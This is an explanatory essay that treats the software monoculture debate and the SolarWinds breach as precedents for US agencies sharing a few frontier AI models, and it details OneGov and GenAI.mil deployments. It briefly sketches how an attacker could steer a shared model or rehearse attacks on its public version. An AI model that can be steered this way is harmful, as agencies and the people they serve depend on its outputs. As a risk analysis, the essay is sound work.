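# The software monoculture debate and the SolarWinds breach as precedents for AI models shared across government

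## What agencies share when they use the same software or the same AI model

Computer-security specialists have argued for more than twenty years about what can go wrong for many government agencies at once when they all depend on one product. They mostly had operating systems in mind, but the question now applies to AI too, because US federal agencies, both civilian and military, have come to rely on a few models from the same few companies. The software monoculture debate and the SolarWinds breach may help to answer it.

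In 2003 seven security experts published a report arguing that the dominance of Microsoft Windows endangered national security, because any flaw in it would be present in most of the country's computers. Other specialists replied that deliberately using a mix of operating systems, as the report proposed, would be expensive and add little protection.

In 2020 a security company discovered that attackers had hidden code in an update to Orion, a network-management program made by SolarWinds. The attackers used it to get into at least nine federal agencies, which had installed the update because they trusted the supplier.

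How well either case applies to AI depends on exactly what the agencies share, and "the same product" can mean several quite different arrangements.

### Terms

A vulnerability is a flaw that lets an attacker make a system do something its owner does not allow. For example, an email program has a vulnerability if it runs any attached file without asking. A patch is a change to the software that removes the flaw, such as a new version of the email program that no longer runs attachments. A patch protects only the computers on which it is installed, so attackers can keep exploiting a vulnerability for months after the maker has released a patch.

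If nineteen out of twenty agencies use the same email program, they form a monoculture, a group of systems so similar that one flaw exposes most of them. The word comes from farming, where one blight can destroy a whole field of a single variety. Whether a group is a monoculture depends on the flaw. If twenty agencies use identical email programs but each use a different database, they are a monoculture for an attack on the email program but not for one on a database.

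Correlated failures tend to happen together because they share a cause, as when two agencies' websites go down on the same afternoon because both rent space in one data center. Suppose each of twenty agencies has a 1% chance of a serious failure in any given month. If the failures are independent, at least one agency fails in about 18% of months (1 − 0.99^20), and the chance that all twenty fail together is 0.01^20, which is effectively zero. If every failure comes from one shared cause, no agency fails in 99% of months, and all twenty fail in the other 1%. The average is 0.2 failures a month in both cases, but the difference matters to a government that copes with trouble by moving work from a broken office to a healthy one, because when all twenty fail together, none can take over another's work.

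A supply-chain compromise is an attack that reaches customers through a product or update they trust. For example, an attacker breaks into a company that makes an email program and adds a few lines of malicious code to the next version, which customers then install.

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone with a copy can run and study the model. OpenAI sells access to Astra but does not release its weights. Meta has published the weights of several of its models, so anyone with enough hardware can download them and look for weaknesses in private.

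### Three ways to share

Agencies that run the same operating system share its flaws, but each agency installs the system on its own machines, configures it in its own way and applies patches on its own schedule. An attacker who finds a flaw still has to reach each agency's machines. The attacker can use software to do much of this quickly, but an agency that patches promptly or has a strict firewall may escape. To fix the flaw, the maker writes one patch, which hundreds of IT departments then have to install.

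Agencies that buy from one supplier share its update channel, and they have agreed in advance to accept whatever the supplier signs and sends. An attacker who controls an update needs no other flaw in the agencies' machines. Installing updates quickly, the standard defense for an operating system, then only delivers the attacker's code sooner.

With a hosted service, the agency has no copy of the model. An employee's request goes to computers that the vendor or a cloud company runs, and the answer comes back through an interface. A flaw in the model affects every customer at the same time, as does an outage or any correction the vendor makes. The agency cannot repair the model itself, and it can put off a change only if the vendor lets customers stay on an older version.

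AI deployments can combine all of these. Users on a classified military network cannot send requests to a public data center, so a separate copy of the model's weights has to run inside the network, much as an operating system would. The vendor supplies that copy and will supply its replacements, which makes the vendor an update channel. For the people who work on that network, the model is a hosted service like any other.

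### Federal use of frontier models in late 2026

Through the OneGov program, a civilian agency can buy access to a frontier model on terms that the General Services Administration (GSA), the government's central purchasing agency, has already negotiated for everyone. In August 2025 GSA (2025) announced a first agreement with OpenAI, which supplied ChatGPT Enterprise for $1 per agency. The same month GSA reached a deal for Anthropic's Claude models, which Congress and the courts could join if they approved, and obtained Google's Gemini for Government at $0.47 per agency. In September it added xAI's Grok at $0.42.

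Those were promotional prices, and the agreements that replace them charge by use. In September 2026, GSA announced a 27-month agreement with OpenAI, starting October 1, with a 50% discount on usage and no minimum order. State, local and tribal governments can buy on the same terms. *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* (Wilkinson, 2026) reported that Anthropic followed on October 27 with a 40% discount, and that Google's $0.47 offer was to end on November 15, with no successor yet announced.

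GSA says its AI agreements have expanded access to AI tools for roughly 3.5 million federal employees, but that figure doesn't show how many of them use a model or which one they choose. OpenAI counts over 1 million government employees with access to ChatGPT under the earlier agreements, according to FedScoop's *OpenAI, GSA strike OneGov deal for ChatGPT through 2028*. OpenAI also says the new deal reaches about 23 million people. Since that is far more than GSA's federal count, most of them must work for states, cities and tribes.

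GSA also runs its own platform, USAi, where agencies can try out models from several vendors side by side. GSA launched it in 2025 as a free service, and that December it offered models from Google, Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI (FedTech, 2025). More than 25 agencies were using it by June 2026, and GSA planned to add 16 more by the end of the year (Bordoloi, 2026). In October GSA was turning it into a paid service, and an agency official said in *What do agencies get now that USAi isn't free?* that GSA would handle all acquisition and testing issues for its customers (Bracken, 2026). Agencies on USAi therefore share a tester as well as a list of models. One well-staffed team will probably find more flaws than forty small ones would, but any flaw it misses will go unnoticed at all forty agencies.

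The largest single deployment with published user numbers is GenAI.mil, an AI platform that the Department of Defense (which the administration has renamed the Department of War) opened in December 2025 to all its service members, civilians and contractors. It passed one million users within two months, according to the department's *GenAI.mil's Rapid Expansion Continues With OpenAI Partnership*. By June 2026 the department counted over 1.6 million. At the end of August, MeriTalk reported 1.7 million users out of a workforce of more than 3 million.

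James Mazol, a deputy undersecretary of defense, said in September that about half a million of these people use generative AI nearly every day (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'*). A day later, the department's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, spoke of up to 2 million users a week (MeriTalk, *Pentagon Official*). A weekly count cannot exceed the number of people who have ever used the platform, so one of the two figures is wrong. The lower one is safer to use because it matches the department's written announcements.

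Mazol also said that when the current administration took office, roughly 80,000 people in the department used generative AI, with what he called "homebrew, bespoke models" from the Air Force Research Laboratory and elsewhere. GenAI.mil replaced that small, mixed population with a very large one that was almost completely uniform for nearly nine months, because Gemini was the only frontier model on offer. Military versions of ChatGPT and Grok arrived on August 31, 2026. Lopez wrote in *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*, for the department's news service, that users could now get "a first, second and third opinion". DefenseScoop reported that officials had also planned to offer Claude, but a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic ended that plan.

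By May 2026, people on the platform had set up hundreds of thousands of agents, according to the War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements*. An agent is a program that uses a model to carry out a task over several steps, often by operating other software. A flaw in the model is therefore a flaw in every agent built on it, including agents whose owners have moved to another job.

The same announcement covers the classified networks. On May 1, 2026, the department reached agreements with eight companies: SpaceX (which now includes xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, the start-up Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. Their systems may run at Impact Level 6, the department's grade for networks with secret data, and at Impact Level 7, a semi-official label for more sensitive networks. A Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense (2026) that some of the companies already had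 contracts while others were still settling details. In September, Mazol still spoke of frontier models on the secret and top-secret networks in the future tense, so it is unclear how much is running there. The eight companies do not amount to eight separate models, because Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle are large cloud hosts that often run models made by others.

### Which layers are common

An AI deployment has several layers, and two agencies can have some of them in common and keep the others apart.

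| Layer | What it is | Same at different agencies? |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The trained model itself | Yes, if they use the same version of the same model |
| Safety training | Training that teaches the model to refuse certain requests | Yes, wherever the weights are the same, because its results are stored in them |
| Filters | Separate programs that screen requests and answers | Possibly; a vendor can set them differently for each customer |
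| Hosting | The computers that run the model | Usually within one platform, less often across platforms |
| Vendor staff | The people who train, update and repair the model | At least in part; security clearances may divide the teams |
| Data | The files and databases the model can read | Mostly separate |
| Permissions | What a given user or agent may see and do | Mostly separate |
| Connected tools | Other software the model can operate, such as email | Mostly separate |

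The weights, and the layers the vendor supplies with them, largely determine how many agencies have a given flaw. The harm it does at each agency depends more on data, permissions and tools. MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy* describes two Army projects that show how much this harm could vary. Staff Sgt. Star is a chatbot that answers recruiters' questions from a curated set of approved procedures. The other project is an agent, built by a Pentagon team with soldiers of the 101st Airborne Division, that does part of a cyber workflow and has cut it from 100 hours to 15. If both ran on the same flawed model, an attacker might get a recruiter to file the wrong waiver through the chatbot and interfere with the defense of a network through the agent.

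Separate permissions also protect less than they seem to. Garrett Lee, a sales executive at the chipmaker and software company Broadcom, gave a hypothetical example at the event MeriTalk covered. A logistics model can read maintenance schedules, supply data, equipment readiness and deployment plans, all of them properly controlled. When somebody asks it which units are likely to be in trouble over the next 60 days, it produces an assessment of military weak points that no single document contained. An attacker who can steer such a model gets the assessment without stealing the files and analyzing them.

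The military is also bringing its separate layers together. The department's data office now connects 800 data sources for about 3 million users, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Officials Detail Push to Make Data Ready for Mission AI*. Its deputy head, Andrew Mapes, said that top leaders expect units to share their data and that the department designed GenAI.mil to bring models to data that users already have. In June the War Department moved GAMECHANGER, a tool for searching its policies, onto GenAI.mil so that every employee could access it. There are good reasons for these changes, but each one increases how much a single flaw could affect.

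Several of the "yes" and "possibly" entries in the table rest on inference, because vendors and agencies have published little about the layers. The fullest public description of a military deployment is probably OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026). OpenAI describes a "custom version" of ChatGPT that runs in an authorized government cloud, has safeguards "at the model and platform level", and keeps the department's data out of the training of OpenAI's public models. OpenAI does not say whether this version has the same weights as the public ChatGPT. "Custom" could mean that OpenAI trained the model further for military use, or only that it put different instructions and filters around the same model. If the weights are the same, anyone with a ChatGPT account can practice attacks on something very close to what the department uses. Further training might make that practice less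 useful, but how much less would have to be tested. It is also unclear whether the government versions of Gemini and Grok have the same weights as the public ones.

It is also unclear which companies host the models that civilian agencies use. Agencies can order ChatGPT from OpenAI, through a reseller or through a cloud marketplace, so two agencies with the same model may be running it on different companies' computers. In that case, a failure at one host would not affect the agency using the other. GSA's announcement gives no breakdown of orders by route.

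The least public information is available about the classified networks. In May, the department named companies but no models. In her office's *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026), Senator Warren objected to how little the department tells Congress and the public about its use of these tools. The announcements also omit two facts that would matter a great deal in an emergency: who at a vendor can change a model already running on a government network, and how long a correction to the public version takes to reach the classified copy.

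## The case that one dominant operating system endangered national security

In 2003 almost every desktop computer ran Windows, both in homes and in government offices. *CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003) cited one estimate that Windows made up 94% of the consumer client software sold in the United States in 2002, meaning software for the computers people work at rather than for servers. Another estimate it cited put Windows' market share above 97%. The paper argued that this dominance put the country's infrastructure at risk and that governments had to act.

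The seven authors were well known in computer security. Daniel Geer, the principal author, was chief technology officer of the consulting firm @stake. Bruce Schneier had designed the Blowfish encryption algorithm, and Rebecca Bace had led the National Security Agency's first major research program on detecting intruders.

### From shared flaws to cascades

Most attacks on computers harm only the computers' owners. Geer and colleagues argued that an attack can threaten a whole society only if the target is unique and indispensable, like the computer that handles a city's 911 calls, or if the attack causes a cascade failure, in which each computer it takes over then attacks others. Later that year Geer called these the only two kinds of computer risk that truly matter to a nation.

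*CyberInsecurity* treated unique targets as a lesser concern than cascades. A government knows where such targets are and can pay for people and equipment to protect them, and the paper argued that advanced countries had mostly done so. The risk of a cascade is highest among home users and small offices, which have no security staff.

The paper's examples of cascades were worms, programs that copy themselves from computer to computer over a network. A worm exploits one or more specific flaws. If one computer in fifty has such a flaw, 49 out of 50 attempts fail, whereas nearly every attempt succeeds if nearly every computer has it. Each newly infected computer then attacks others.

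Keeping identical spare equipment does little against a worm. If an office's server breaks down at random, the spare will nearly always still be working. But a worm that gets into the server through a flaw in its operating system can get into the spare through the same flaw, perhaps in the same minute. *CyberInsecurity: The Cost of Monopoly* accepted that duplicating equipment is a cheap and well-tested protection against random faults. Against failures that spread from machine to machine, it recommended different equipment, so that a spare with another operating system would still be running after the worm had passed.

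*CyberInsecurity: The Cost of Monopoly* predicted that the danger would grow quickly. The number of networked computers was rising by about 50% a year and each new machine was more powerful, so the paper estimated that the computing power available to attackers doubled every ten months. New computer owners also knew less about security than earlier ones.

The arithmetic in this part of the report is loose. The report gives the growth in computing power as a factor of 2.7 a year and the doubling time as ten months, but at that rate computing power would double in about eight and a half months. The report also uses Reed's law, a rule of thumb that the value of a network with N users grows as 2^N, to conclude that 50% more users would multiply the value by 2^1.5, or 2.8. The rule actually gives a factor of 2^(N/2), which is absurdly large for any real network. Nothing later in the argument depends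 on these numbers.

### Complexity and lock-in

A monoculture is much more alarming when the software has many flaws, and the authors thought Windows had many because it was so complex. They used the rule that complexity grows with the square of the amount of code. Microsoft's operating systems had an estimated four to six times as much code as competing ones, so the authors judged them 15 to 35 times as complex and said the default assumption must be that they had 15 to 35 times as many flaws.

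This is probably the weakest step in the report. The report did not count the flaws in any system, and its result depends entirely on the squaring. Robert Dacey, an official at the General Accounting Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, used a different rule of thumb in *Information Security* (2003), his testimony to a House subcommittee two weeks before the report came out. He said most estimates ran to as many as 20 flaws per thousand lines of code. If flaws grow in proportion to code, four to six times as much code means four to six times as many flaws. Even so, by Dacey's figures, the roughly 35 million lines of Windows 2000 could contain up to 700,000 flaws, although most flaws do not create security vulnerabilities.

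The paper also criticized lock-in, which keeps customers on a product because leaving it costs too much. Microsoft had joined Office, its browser and Windows through complicated, undocumented interfaces, so competitors could not easily make substitutes for any one part. A company with years of documents in Office formats had to keep Office, which in practice meant keeping Windows. Suppliers and customers who wanted to exchange files with that company needed Office and Windows too.

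Lock-in mattered for security because it kept customers from leaving even when the flaws worried them. Geer and colleagues also thought that tight integration made the software itself less safe. Programmers take more care over a component that must accept input from unfamiliar software than over one they expect to connect only to their own company's products. And when all the parts of a system depend on each other, fixing one can easily break another. As evidence that such tight integration was unnecessary, they pointed to Apple's Safari browser, which used a general-purpose library that a programmer could easily replace.

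"CyberInsecurity: The Cost of Monopoly" argued that patches would not solve the problem. Microsoft had issued 39 mandatory patches in 2003 by mid-September, about one a week. Many home users did not understand patches, and operators of critical systems were afraid to install them without long testing in case they broke something important. Unpatched flaws therefore accumulated on the computers of the least skilled users and in some of the most important systems.

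### The worms of 2001 to 2003

The case relied mainly on two worms, Nimda and Slammer, but Code Red and Blaster, from the same years, are equally relevant. Moore, Shannon and claffy, in *Code-Red*, and Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003), in *Inside the Slammer Worm*, counted infected machines by watching blocks of unused Internet addresses. A worm that picks its targets at random will eventually attack such a block, revealing the address of the infected machine. For Nimda and Blaster, the table uses figures that Dacey took from other people's reports and gave to Congress.

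| Worm | Main outbreak | Software with the flaw | Computers infected | Speed | Age of the patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code Red | July 19, 2001 | Microsoft's web server | More than 359,000 | Under 14 hours, with 2,000 a minute at the peak | 23 days |
| Nimda | September 2001 | Microsoft's web server and browser | Hundreds of thousands | No figure | About a month |
| Slammer | January 25, 2003 | Microsoft's SQL Server database and a smaller version of it | At least 75,000 | 90% of vulnerable machines within 10 minutes | About six months |
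| Blaster | August 11, 2003 | Windows itself | More than 120,000 | Within 36 hours | 26 days |

Counts of infected computers are rough and mostly too low. Slammer's author made mistakes in the code that chose its targets, so many copies never sent anything to the addresses that researchers were watching. The count for Blaster is much less certain. Network monitors recorded about 106,000 addresses spreading it in one day, but Microsoft reported that its removal tool helped clean 8 million infected computers in January 2004. Geer and colleagues wrote that Nimda and Slammer had "attacked millions" of Windows computers. That may be true if it includes machines that the worms tried and failed to infect, but it is far above the measured infections for Slammer. For Nimda, the closest figure is a forecast in eWeek's *Latest Worm Nimda Spreads Via Many Paths*, which reported that a security vendor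 expected the worm to eventually reach some 2 million machines.

Code Red and Slammer attacked server and database programs that only some Windows machines ran, so the 94% share of client software does little to explain why they spread. They do show how fast a worm can move once enough machines have the same flaw.

Slammer spread quickly because the whole worm fitted into one 404-byte packet, which an infected computer could send without waiting for a reply. Code Red had to open a connection to each address and wait for an answer. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) reports that the number of Slammer infections doubled every 8.5 seconds in the first minutes. At that rate, one infected machine becomes 75,000 in a little over two minutes. Growth slowed after about three minutes because the worm had filled the networks it was using. Many network operators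 were blocking its traffic within an hour, but by then it had infected almost every vulnerable computer. Blaster spread more slowly, though its infections still doubled about every nine minutes at first.

Slammer contained no instructions to damage anything, but its traffic alone disabled data-entry terminals at the 911 center in Bellevue, Washington, and part of Bank of America's cash machine network. Dacey also reported canceled flights and an infected network at a nuclear power plant, where computers could no longer communicate and two important systems were down. Blaster forced the Maryland Motor Vehicle Administration to close. The 911 center doesn't fit neatly into the paper's division of risks. The paper lists emergency calls among the unique targets that a government can protect separately, but a cascade among ordinary machines still reached the center.

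The harm also reached equipment that the worms could not infect. Code Red made some printers, routers and modems crash, and Slammer overloaded network switches at the University of California, Berkeley. The paper itself noted that other companies' systems can suffer when Microsoft's are infected. An office with a different operating system could therefore have kept its computers running but still lost its internet connection.

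Code Red reportedly led the Pentagon to briefly shut its public websites and the Treasury's Financial Management Service to disconnect from the Internet. But few of the infected machines were identifiably federal. CAIDA (2001), an Internet measurement center in San Diego, found 136 addresses ending in .mil and 213 ending in .gov among the 359,000 infected machines. That count omits any government machine without such an address.

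In August 2001 another worm, CodeRedII, began to exploit the same flaw. Seven times out of eight it tried an address close to that of the infected machine, which works well if organizations run the same software throughout. Otherwise it tried a completely random address. CodeRedII also left a back door, a hidden way for an attacker to control the machine later.

### What the patches had already fixed

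Microsoft had already released patches for the flaws behind all four worms. CERT/CC (2001), a center that coordinates responses to computer attacks, reported that one cumulative patch covered every web-server flaw Nimda used. Microsoft had warned about one of those flaws in 2000. The problem may therefore have been careless owners, and a country of well-patched Windows machines might have been safe.

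Code Red gives some reason to doubt that owners would ever patch quickly enough. Its author programmed it to stop spreading on the 20th of each month and start again on the 1st. When it restarted on August 1, 2001, it infected about 275,000 machines by midnight, only about a quarter fewer than on July 19. Moore and colleagues attributed the drop to patching. Almost two weeks after the first outbreak, most of the vulnerable machines were apparently still unpatched. Slammer infected some of Microsoft's own systems six months after Microsoft released the patch.

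Federal agencies fared better against Blaster. FedCIRC, the government's incident-response center at the time, told agencies about the patch the day after Microsoft released it and later asked them to report their progress. Many replied that they had patched every system, and agencies reported only a minimal number of Blaster infections, according to Dacey. But a week after Blaster, a worm called Welchia used the same flaw and reportedly affected parts of the Departments of Defense and Veterans Affairs. Welchia tried to install the missing patch on the machines it infected, but created so much traffic that it blocked their networks. Agencies that shared an operating system could evidently protect most of their machines when they were pressed to patch and had almost four weeks to do it.

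### The remedies and the 50% limit

Geer and colleagues proposed making it easier for customers to leave Microsoft. They did not want a court to split it into an operating-system company and an applications company, because that would create two monopolies. Under their proposal, Microsoft would have to support a long list of its applications on a long list of platforms. For example, governments could forbid it to release Office for Windows until it had equivalent versions for Linux and Mac OS X. Alternatively, Microsoft would have to document and standardize interfaces such as those of Exchange, its email server, so that other companies could make substitutes. They also wanted customers to be able to sue over harm from security flaws, and they argued that a company that locks in its customers should be responsible when the monoculture fails.

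The report ends with three measures that the authors thought would bring lasting improvement even without the rest:

- Microsoft should publish the interface specifications for the major components of Windows and Office.
- It should help other companies to supply alternative components, much as "plug and play" had done for hardware.
- It should work with groups of other vendors on future specifications, as Internet engineers do when they agree on new protocols.

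The best-known remedy, which is not on that list, is a rule that no operating system may make up more than 50% of the installed base in a critical industry or in a government. "CyberInsecurity: The Cost of Monopoly" proposed it for governments that found they could not change Microsoft's behavior, and said it "would moot monoculture risk".

They gave the number in a single sentence, with no calculation or source. A 50% limit would certainly have helped against a worm that used one Windows flaw, because at least half of the machines would not have had the flaw. But it is much harder to see why the limit would have eliminated the risk.

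Half the US government's computers would still have been a very large target, with many more than 20,000 machines. The Slammer worm caused trouble around the world with perhaps 80,000 vulnerable machines to infect. Moore and colleagues concluded from its speed that attackers would now find small populations worth attacking, and estimated that a similar worm could infect 20,000 hosts in under an hour.

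An attacker could also target both halves with one worm that exploits a flaw in each operating system. "CyberInsecurity: The Cost of Monopoly" noted that Nimda could use any of five vulnerabilities, and that the most skilled attackers already combined several in one worm. Attacking two operating systems takes more work and knowledge, so a 50% limit would still have stopped some attackers, but they would tend to be amateurs.

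The rule also did not specify whether it applied to each agency or to the government as a whole. If it applied to the government as a whole, half the agencies could run Windows and the other half Linux. A Windows worm might then disable every computer at the agency that pays pensions while leaving the weather service untouched. If every agency had to have a mix, no agency would lose all its computers, but every IT department would have to maintain two systems.

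The report also does not say what counts as one operating system. Blaster's flaw was present in Windows NT 4.0, 2000 and XP, so a rule that counted these as three products would have given no protection against it. Routers, which direct traffic between networks, have operating systems too, and Cisco had about 82% of the router market, according to Dacey. Cisco announced a critical flaw in its router software on July 16, 2003, the same day Microsoft announced the one behind Blaster. Nobody had reported a successful attack on the Cisco flaw by early September. A strict reading of the 50% rule would have covered Cisco as well, but the report is almost entirely about Microsoft.

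Geer debated Scott Charney of Microsoft in June 2004. Part of his text, *Is an Operating System Monoculture a Threat to Security?* (Geer, 2004), replied to the security engineer Marcus Ranum, who had argued that Windows machines differ too much in their settings to form a monoculture. Geer answered that even machines that are not identical form a monoculture once their common vulnerability passes a critical threshold, and that people may recognize the threshold only after they have crossed it. If that is right, nobody could have known in 2003 that 50% was below the threshold, which makes the number look even more arbitrary.

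Route Fifty's *Microsoft and cotton* expected enforcement to require an intrusive bureaucracy, and asked whether the government would make a critical industry use second-best software once the best had reached its quota. The authors who proposed the 50% limit may have meant it only as a round number for starting a discussion. They told reporters that they wanted to raise awareness, not prescribe solutions, though a "total prohibition of monoculture" is hard to read as anything but a prescription.

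### Who stood to gain

The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, published the report. CCIA's members included Microsoft's competitors Sun Microsystems and Oracle, and the group had argued against Microsoft in antitrust cases since the 1990s. It presented the report at its annual Washington meeting. Udell noted with some amusement in *Monoculture on the Potomac* that a yacht cruise and dinner for the guests followed.

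CCIA wrote in its introduction that it and the authors had reached their conclusions independently. Geer called the report a personal initiative that nobody had paid for. The introduction is harsher than the report itself, and the two are easy to confuse. Route Fifty, for instance, said the report accused Microsoft of making its software complex to "illegally shut out" competitors, but that phrase comes from CCIA's introduction.

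The trade group's interests do not weaken the reasoning about worms, which anyone can check. Those interests are a better reason to be careful about the remedies, because published interfaces and a Linux version of Office would have helped Microsoft's competitors win customers whether or not these measures ever stopped a worm.

Geer lost his job at @stake over the report. The company, which had Microsoft as a client, dated his departure to September 23, the day before publication. It said it had not sanctioned his participation or the report's release, and that the report's values and opinions were not in line with its own. It also called the report "CCIA-sponsored", but Geer said CCIA had neither commissioned nor paid for it. Geer and the company agreed that he had acted on his own, not for @stake. According to Udell, most news reports at the time said the company had fired him, and a few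 said he had resigned. It is unclear whether Microsoft had any part in his departure.

### The bet against unknown flaws

Udell agreed that the Microsoft monoculture was a security risk, but he found the report unsatisfactory. He shared an objection from the technology news site The Register, that the real problem was bad design and that a monoculture of well-designed software need not be dangerous. The worms fit that objection quite well, since all four used flaws that Microsoft could have avoided and had already repaired.

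Geer had a good answer to this in the 2004 debate. He pointed out that every worldwide worm until then had used a publicly known flaw, and asked where the undisclosed ones were. Security researchers who find a flaw usually assume they were not the first. Some of the earlier finders will have kept quiet, and the maker has no reason to write a patch until somebody discloses the flaw.

An undisclosed flaw is present on every machine that runs the software, because owners cannot patch it. Suppose 95% of computers run Windows and owners have patched four out of five of those against a known flaw. That flaw exposes 19% of all computers, while an unknown one exposes the full 95%. Geer concluded that a country which settles on one operating system is making the largest possible bet against unknown flaws. Better design reduces the number of such flaws, but nobody can show that it has eliminated them.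 The agencies that escaped Blaster had almost four weeks' warning, but they would have had none for an undisclosed flaw.

Geer's main evidence was an accidental leak. In February 2004 part of the Windows 2000 source code appeared on the Internet, and within a week people had found vulnerabilities by reading it. Geer inferred that several national laboratories must have found these and others long before. He did not say how many flaws there were or how serious they were. The leak does suggest that Windows still contained flaws that a capable reader could find in days. It is a reasonable guess that intelligence services already knew of them, but the leak does not show that they did.

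Geer also cited the Witty worm, which appeared less than 48 hours after the flaw it used was disclosed. The worm was well written and started from more than a hundred machines at once, so its author had probably known about the flaw beforehand. This supports Geer's view that attackers hoard flaws. But Witty attacked a security product with far fewer users than Windows, which counts somewhat against the idea that attackers mainly target the dominant operating system.

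Geer worried most about professional attackers who wanted to go unnoticed. Amateurs were making so many attempts on Windows machines that a careful intruder could hide among those attempts. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory had once estimated that 40% of the connection requests it received were related to attacks. Worms also helped professionals by leaving back doors. A worm that can exploit ten flaws may infect machines that each have a different one of those flaws and leave the same back door on all of them.

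Much of the rest of the debate text is about biology. Geer mentioned that perhaps 1% of the E. coli bacteria in a human gut are mutants, so no single poison is likely to kill them all. He assumed that the lessons of nature apply to computers unless his opponents could prove otherwise. Charney had already objected that virus writers, unlike bacteria, can think. Geer replied that intelligent attackers only speed up the selection. The comparison helps explain the idea, but measurements of real computer worms are much better evidence. Geer also conceded that moving away from the monoculture would be neither cheap nor easy.

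In March 2006 Microsoft announced that Windows Vista would scramble parts of its code differently on different machines, so that an attack built for one copy might fail on the next. This technique, called artificial diversity, automatically varies copies of the same program. Naraine (2006), in *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia*, reported that Geer felt "total vindication". Microsoft had accepted his central argument that too much sameness helps attackers. But customers still depended on one company for every copy, and the 2003 report had asked governments to end that dependence.

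## The case that diversity would not have helped much

Critics objected to the 2003 report for different reasons. Marcus Ranum, the security engineer to whom Geer replied in 2004, denied that Windows computers were a monoculture. Dave Aucsmith and Scott Charney, who both worked for Microsoft, argued mainly that a mix of operating systems would cost a lot and protect very little. In 2010 Bruce Schneier, one of the report's seven authors, accepted much of the criticism.

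### Differences between machines

Ranum argued that a computer's security depends on its settings, patches, firewall rules and antivirus signatures as well as on Windows, and that these vary from one machine to the next. Geer quoted him at length in the 2004 debate. Ranum wrote that there would be a monoculture only if every system had the same software, security policy, antivirus product and patch level, and he was sure that would never happen. In *Re: MJR on Linux/OSS*, a message to a firewall mailing list, Ranum (2005) still called the idea of a software monoculture "ridiculous".

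Differences in software, firewalls and patching protect many machines that run the same operating system. A worm can infect a machine only if the machine is running a particular program, no firewall blocks the worm from reaching it, and the owner hasn't installed the patch. Suppose half of all Windows machines run the program, firewalls shield half of those, and owners have patched three quarters of the rest. Only about 6% of Windows machines are then open to the worm.

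Aucsmith (2003), in *Monocultures are hard to find in practice*, made a related objection. He found problems with two terms used in warnings about monocultures, "essentially the same software" and "cascading failures". Windows and Linux each come in many versions and configurations, so it is not obvious which machines run the same software. For security, at least, the worms suggest that versions count as the same if they share a flaw that one worm can exploit, as several versions of Windows did with Blaster.

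Geer replied that Ranum was thinking of clones, and that a monoculture only needs enough machines with a flaw in common. A flaw shared by 6% of machines might be enough if each infected machine can try 100 others before somebody cleans it up. It would then infect about six others, and each of those would infect about six more. If each machine managed only ten tries, it would infect 0.6 others on average and the outbreak would die out. Whether a worm spreads therefore depends on how fast it is as well as on how alike the machines are.

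Geer said at the debate that system-wide failures become much more likely once one system has more than 50% of the market, or possibly 43%, according to a blogger's notes on the event, *USENIX '04* (cdevers, 2004). But Slammer needed only a tiny fraction of the machines on the Internet. This supports Geer against Ranum, because the variety among real machines did not stop the worm, but it also counts against his 50% threshold.

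Patches and antivirus signatures, which make up much of Ranum's variety, also do little against a flaw that nobody has reported. Even for known flaws, Geer cited a finding by the security company Qualys that patching follows a half-life, with owners patching half of the remaining vulnerable machines in each fixed interval. After five intervals, about 3% are still unpatched, which would be about 31,000 machines in a department with a million computers.

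### What a single system saves

Aucsmith's other argument, in a reply printed alongside an essay by Geer in *Monoculture* (Geer and Aucsmith, 2003), was that companies standardize their computers because it reduces the cost of buying, running and maintaining them. Many also write their own applications, which they would have to write twice if they used two operating systems. He added that an airline standardizes its aircraft and accepts the risk that a design defect will ground them, rather than buying as many types as possible.

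Microsoft had already used this comparison around 2001, when its security managers Lipner and Schmidt compared computers to fleets of trucks or aircraft in *monocultures are for potatoes, not computers*, a reply to an earlier critic, Paul Strassmann. They thought the main benefit of using a single system was expertise, because a team that looks after one system gets to know it well, while a team with several may be "equally inexpert" at all of them. They also pointed out that computers, unlike potatoes, have makers who can change them overnight when a new threat appears.

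The argument about expertise is probably stronger than the one about money because, if it is right, a mix could make an organization less secure. Peter Coffee, a columnist, gave a good example in *Theres More than One Monoculture* (Coffee, 2006). The Morris worm of 1988 got into some machines through the mail program sendmail, which was so hard to configure that administrators had left its debugging mode on. Coffee accepted the report's account of the risks of a software monoculture, but he thought carelessness was a more dangerous kind of monoculture and that more platforms would lead to more mistakes.

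Nobody in the debate seems to have measured the cost of a mix:

- Michael Gartenberg, an analyst at Jupiter Research, said that a company with several systems has to bear the security costs of all of them. InternetNews' *Diversity Not the Answer to Monoculture Computing* quoted him as saying that 16 of the previous year's 29 CERT advisories involved Linux or open-source products, so the alternatives to Windows were not free of flaws either.
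- The research firm Gartner advised organizations in 2003 to deliberately use other platforms in certain areas, as O'Grady (2003), in *Monoculture or Mass Hysteria?*, reported with some scorn. But after the worms of 2003 and 2004, Gartner's John Pescatore told eWEEK that diversity makes the cost of ownership "skyrocket" and that the economics favored standardizing.
- Cowan (2003), in *Re: Heterogeneity as a form of obscurity, and its usefulness*, estimated that two different systems cost the defender about twice as much effort as one, and the attacker about twice as much too.

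Diversity would burden attackers and defenders differently, even though Cowan's estimate makes the burdens sound equal. An attacker who has written a worm for two systems can use it against everybody, but if every agency has to run both systems, each one has to pay for the extra staff and training.

Geer agreed that diversity was expensive but replied, "if you think security is expensive, try insecurity". In his essay in *Monoculture* he argued that sameness has its own rising cost. A farm with a single crop needs more and more fertilizer and pesticide, and he thought the equivalent in computing was system administrators' labor, which hides the true cost. He gave no figures for this either.

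Aucsmith had noted that nature standardizes too, since living things share basic chemistry such as the Krebs cycle, by which cells get energy from food. Geer used the same example in the debate, but said that organisms protect the genes for this shared machinery most, and that working infrastructure has nothing unnecessary or sloppy in it. So a shared core may be acceptable if it is small and very well defended. Windows met neither condition, at least as the 2003 report described it.

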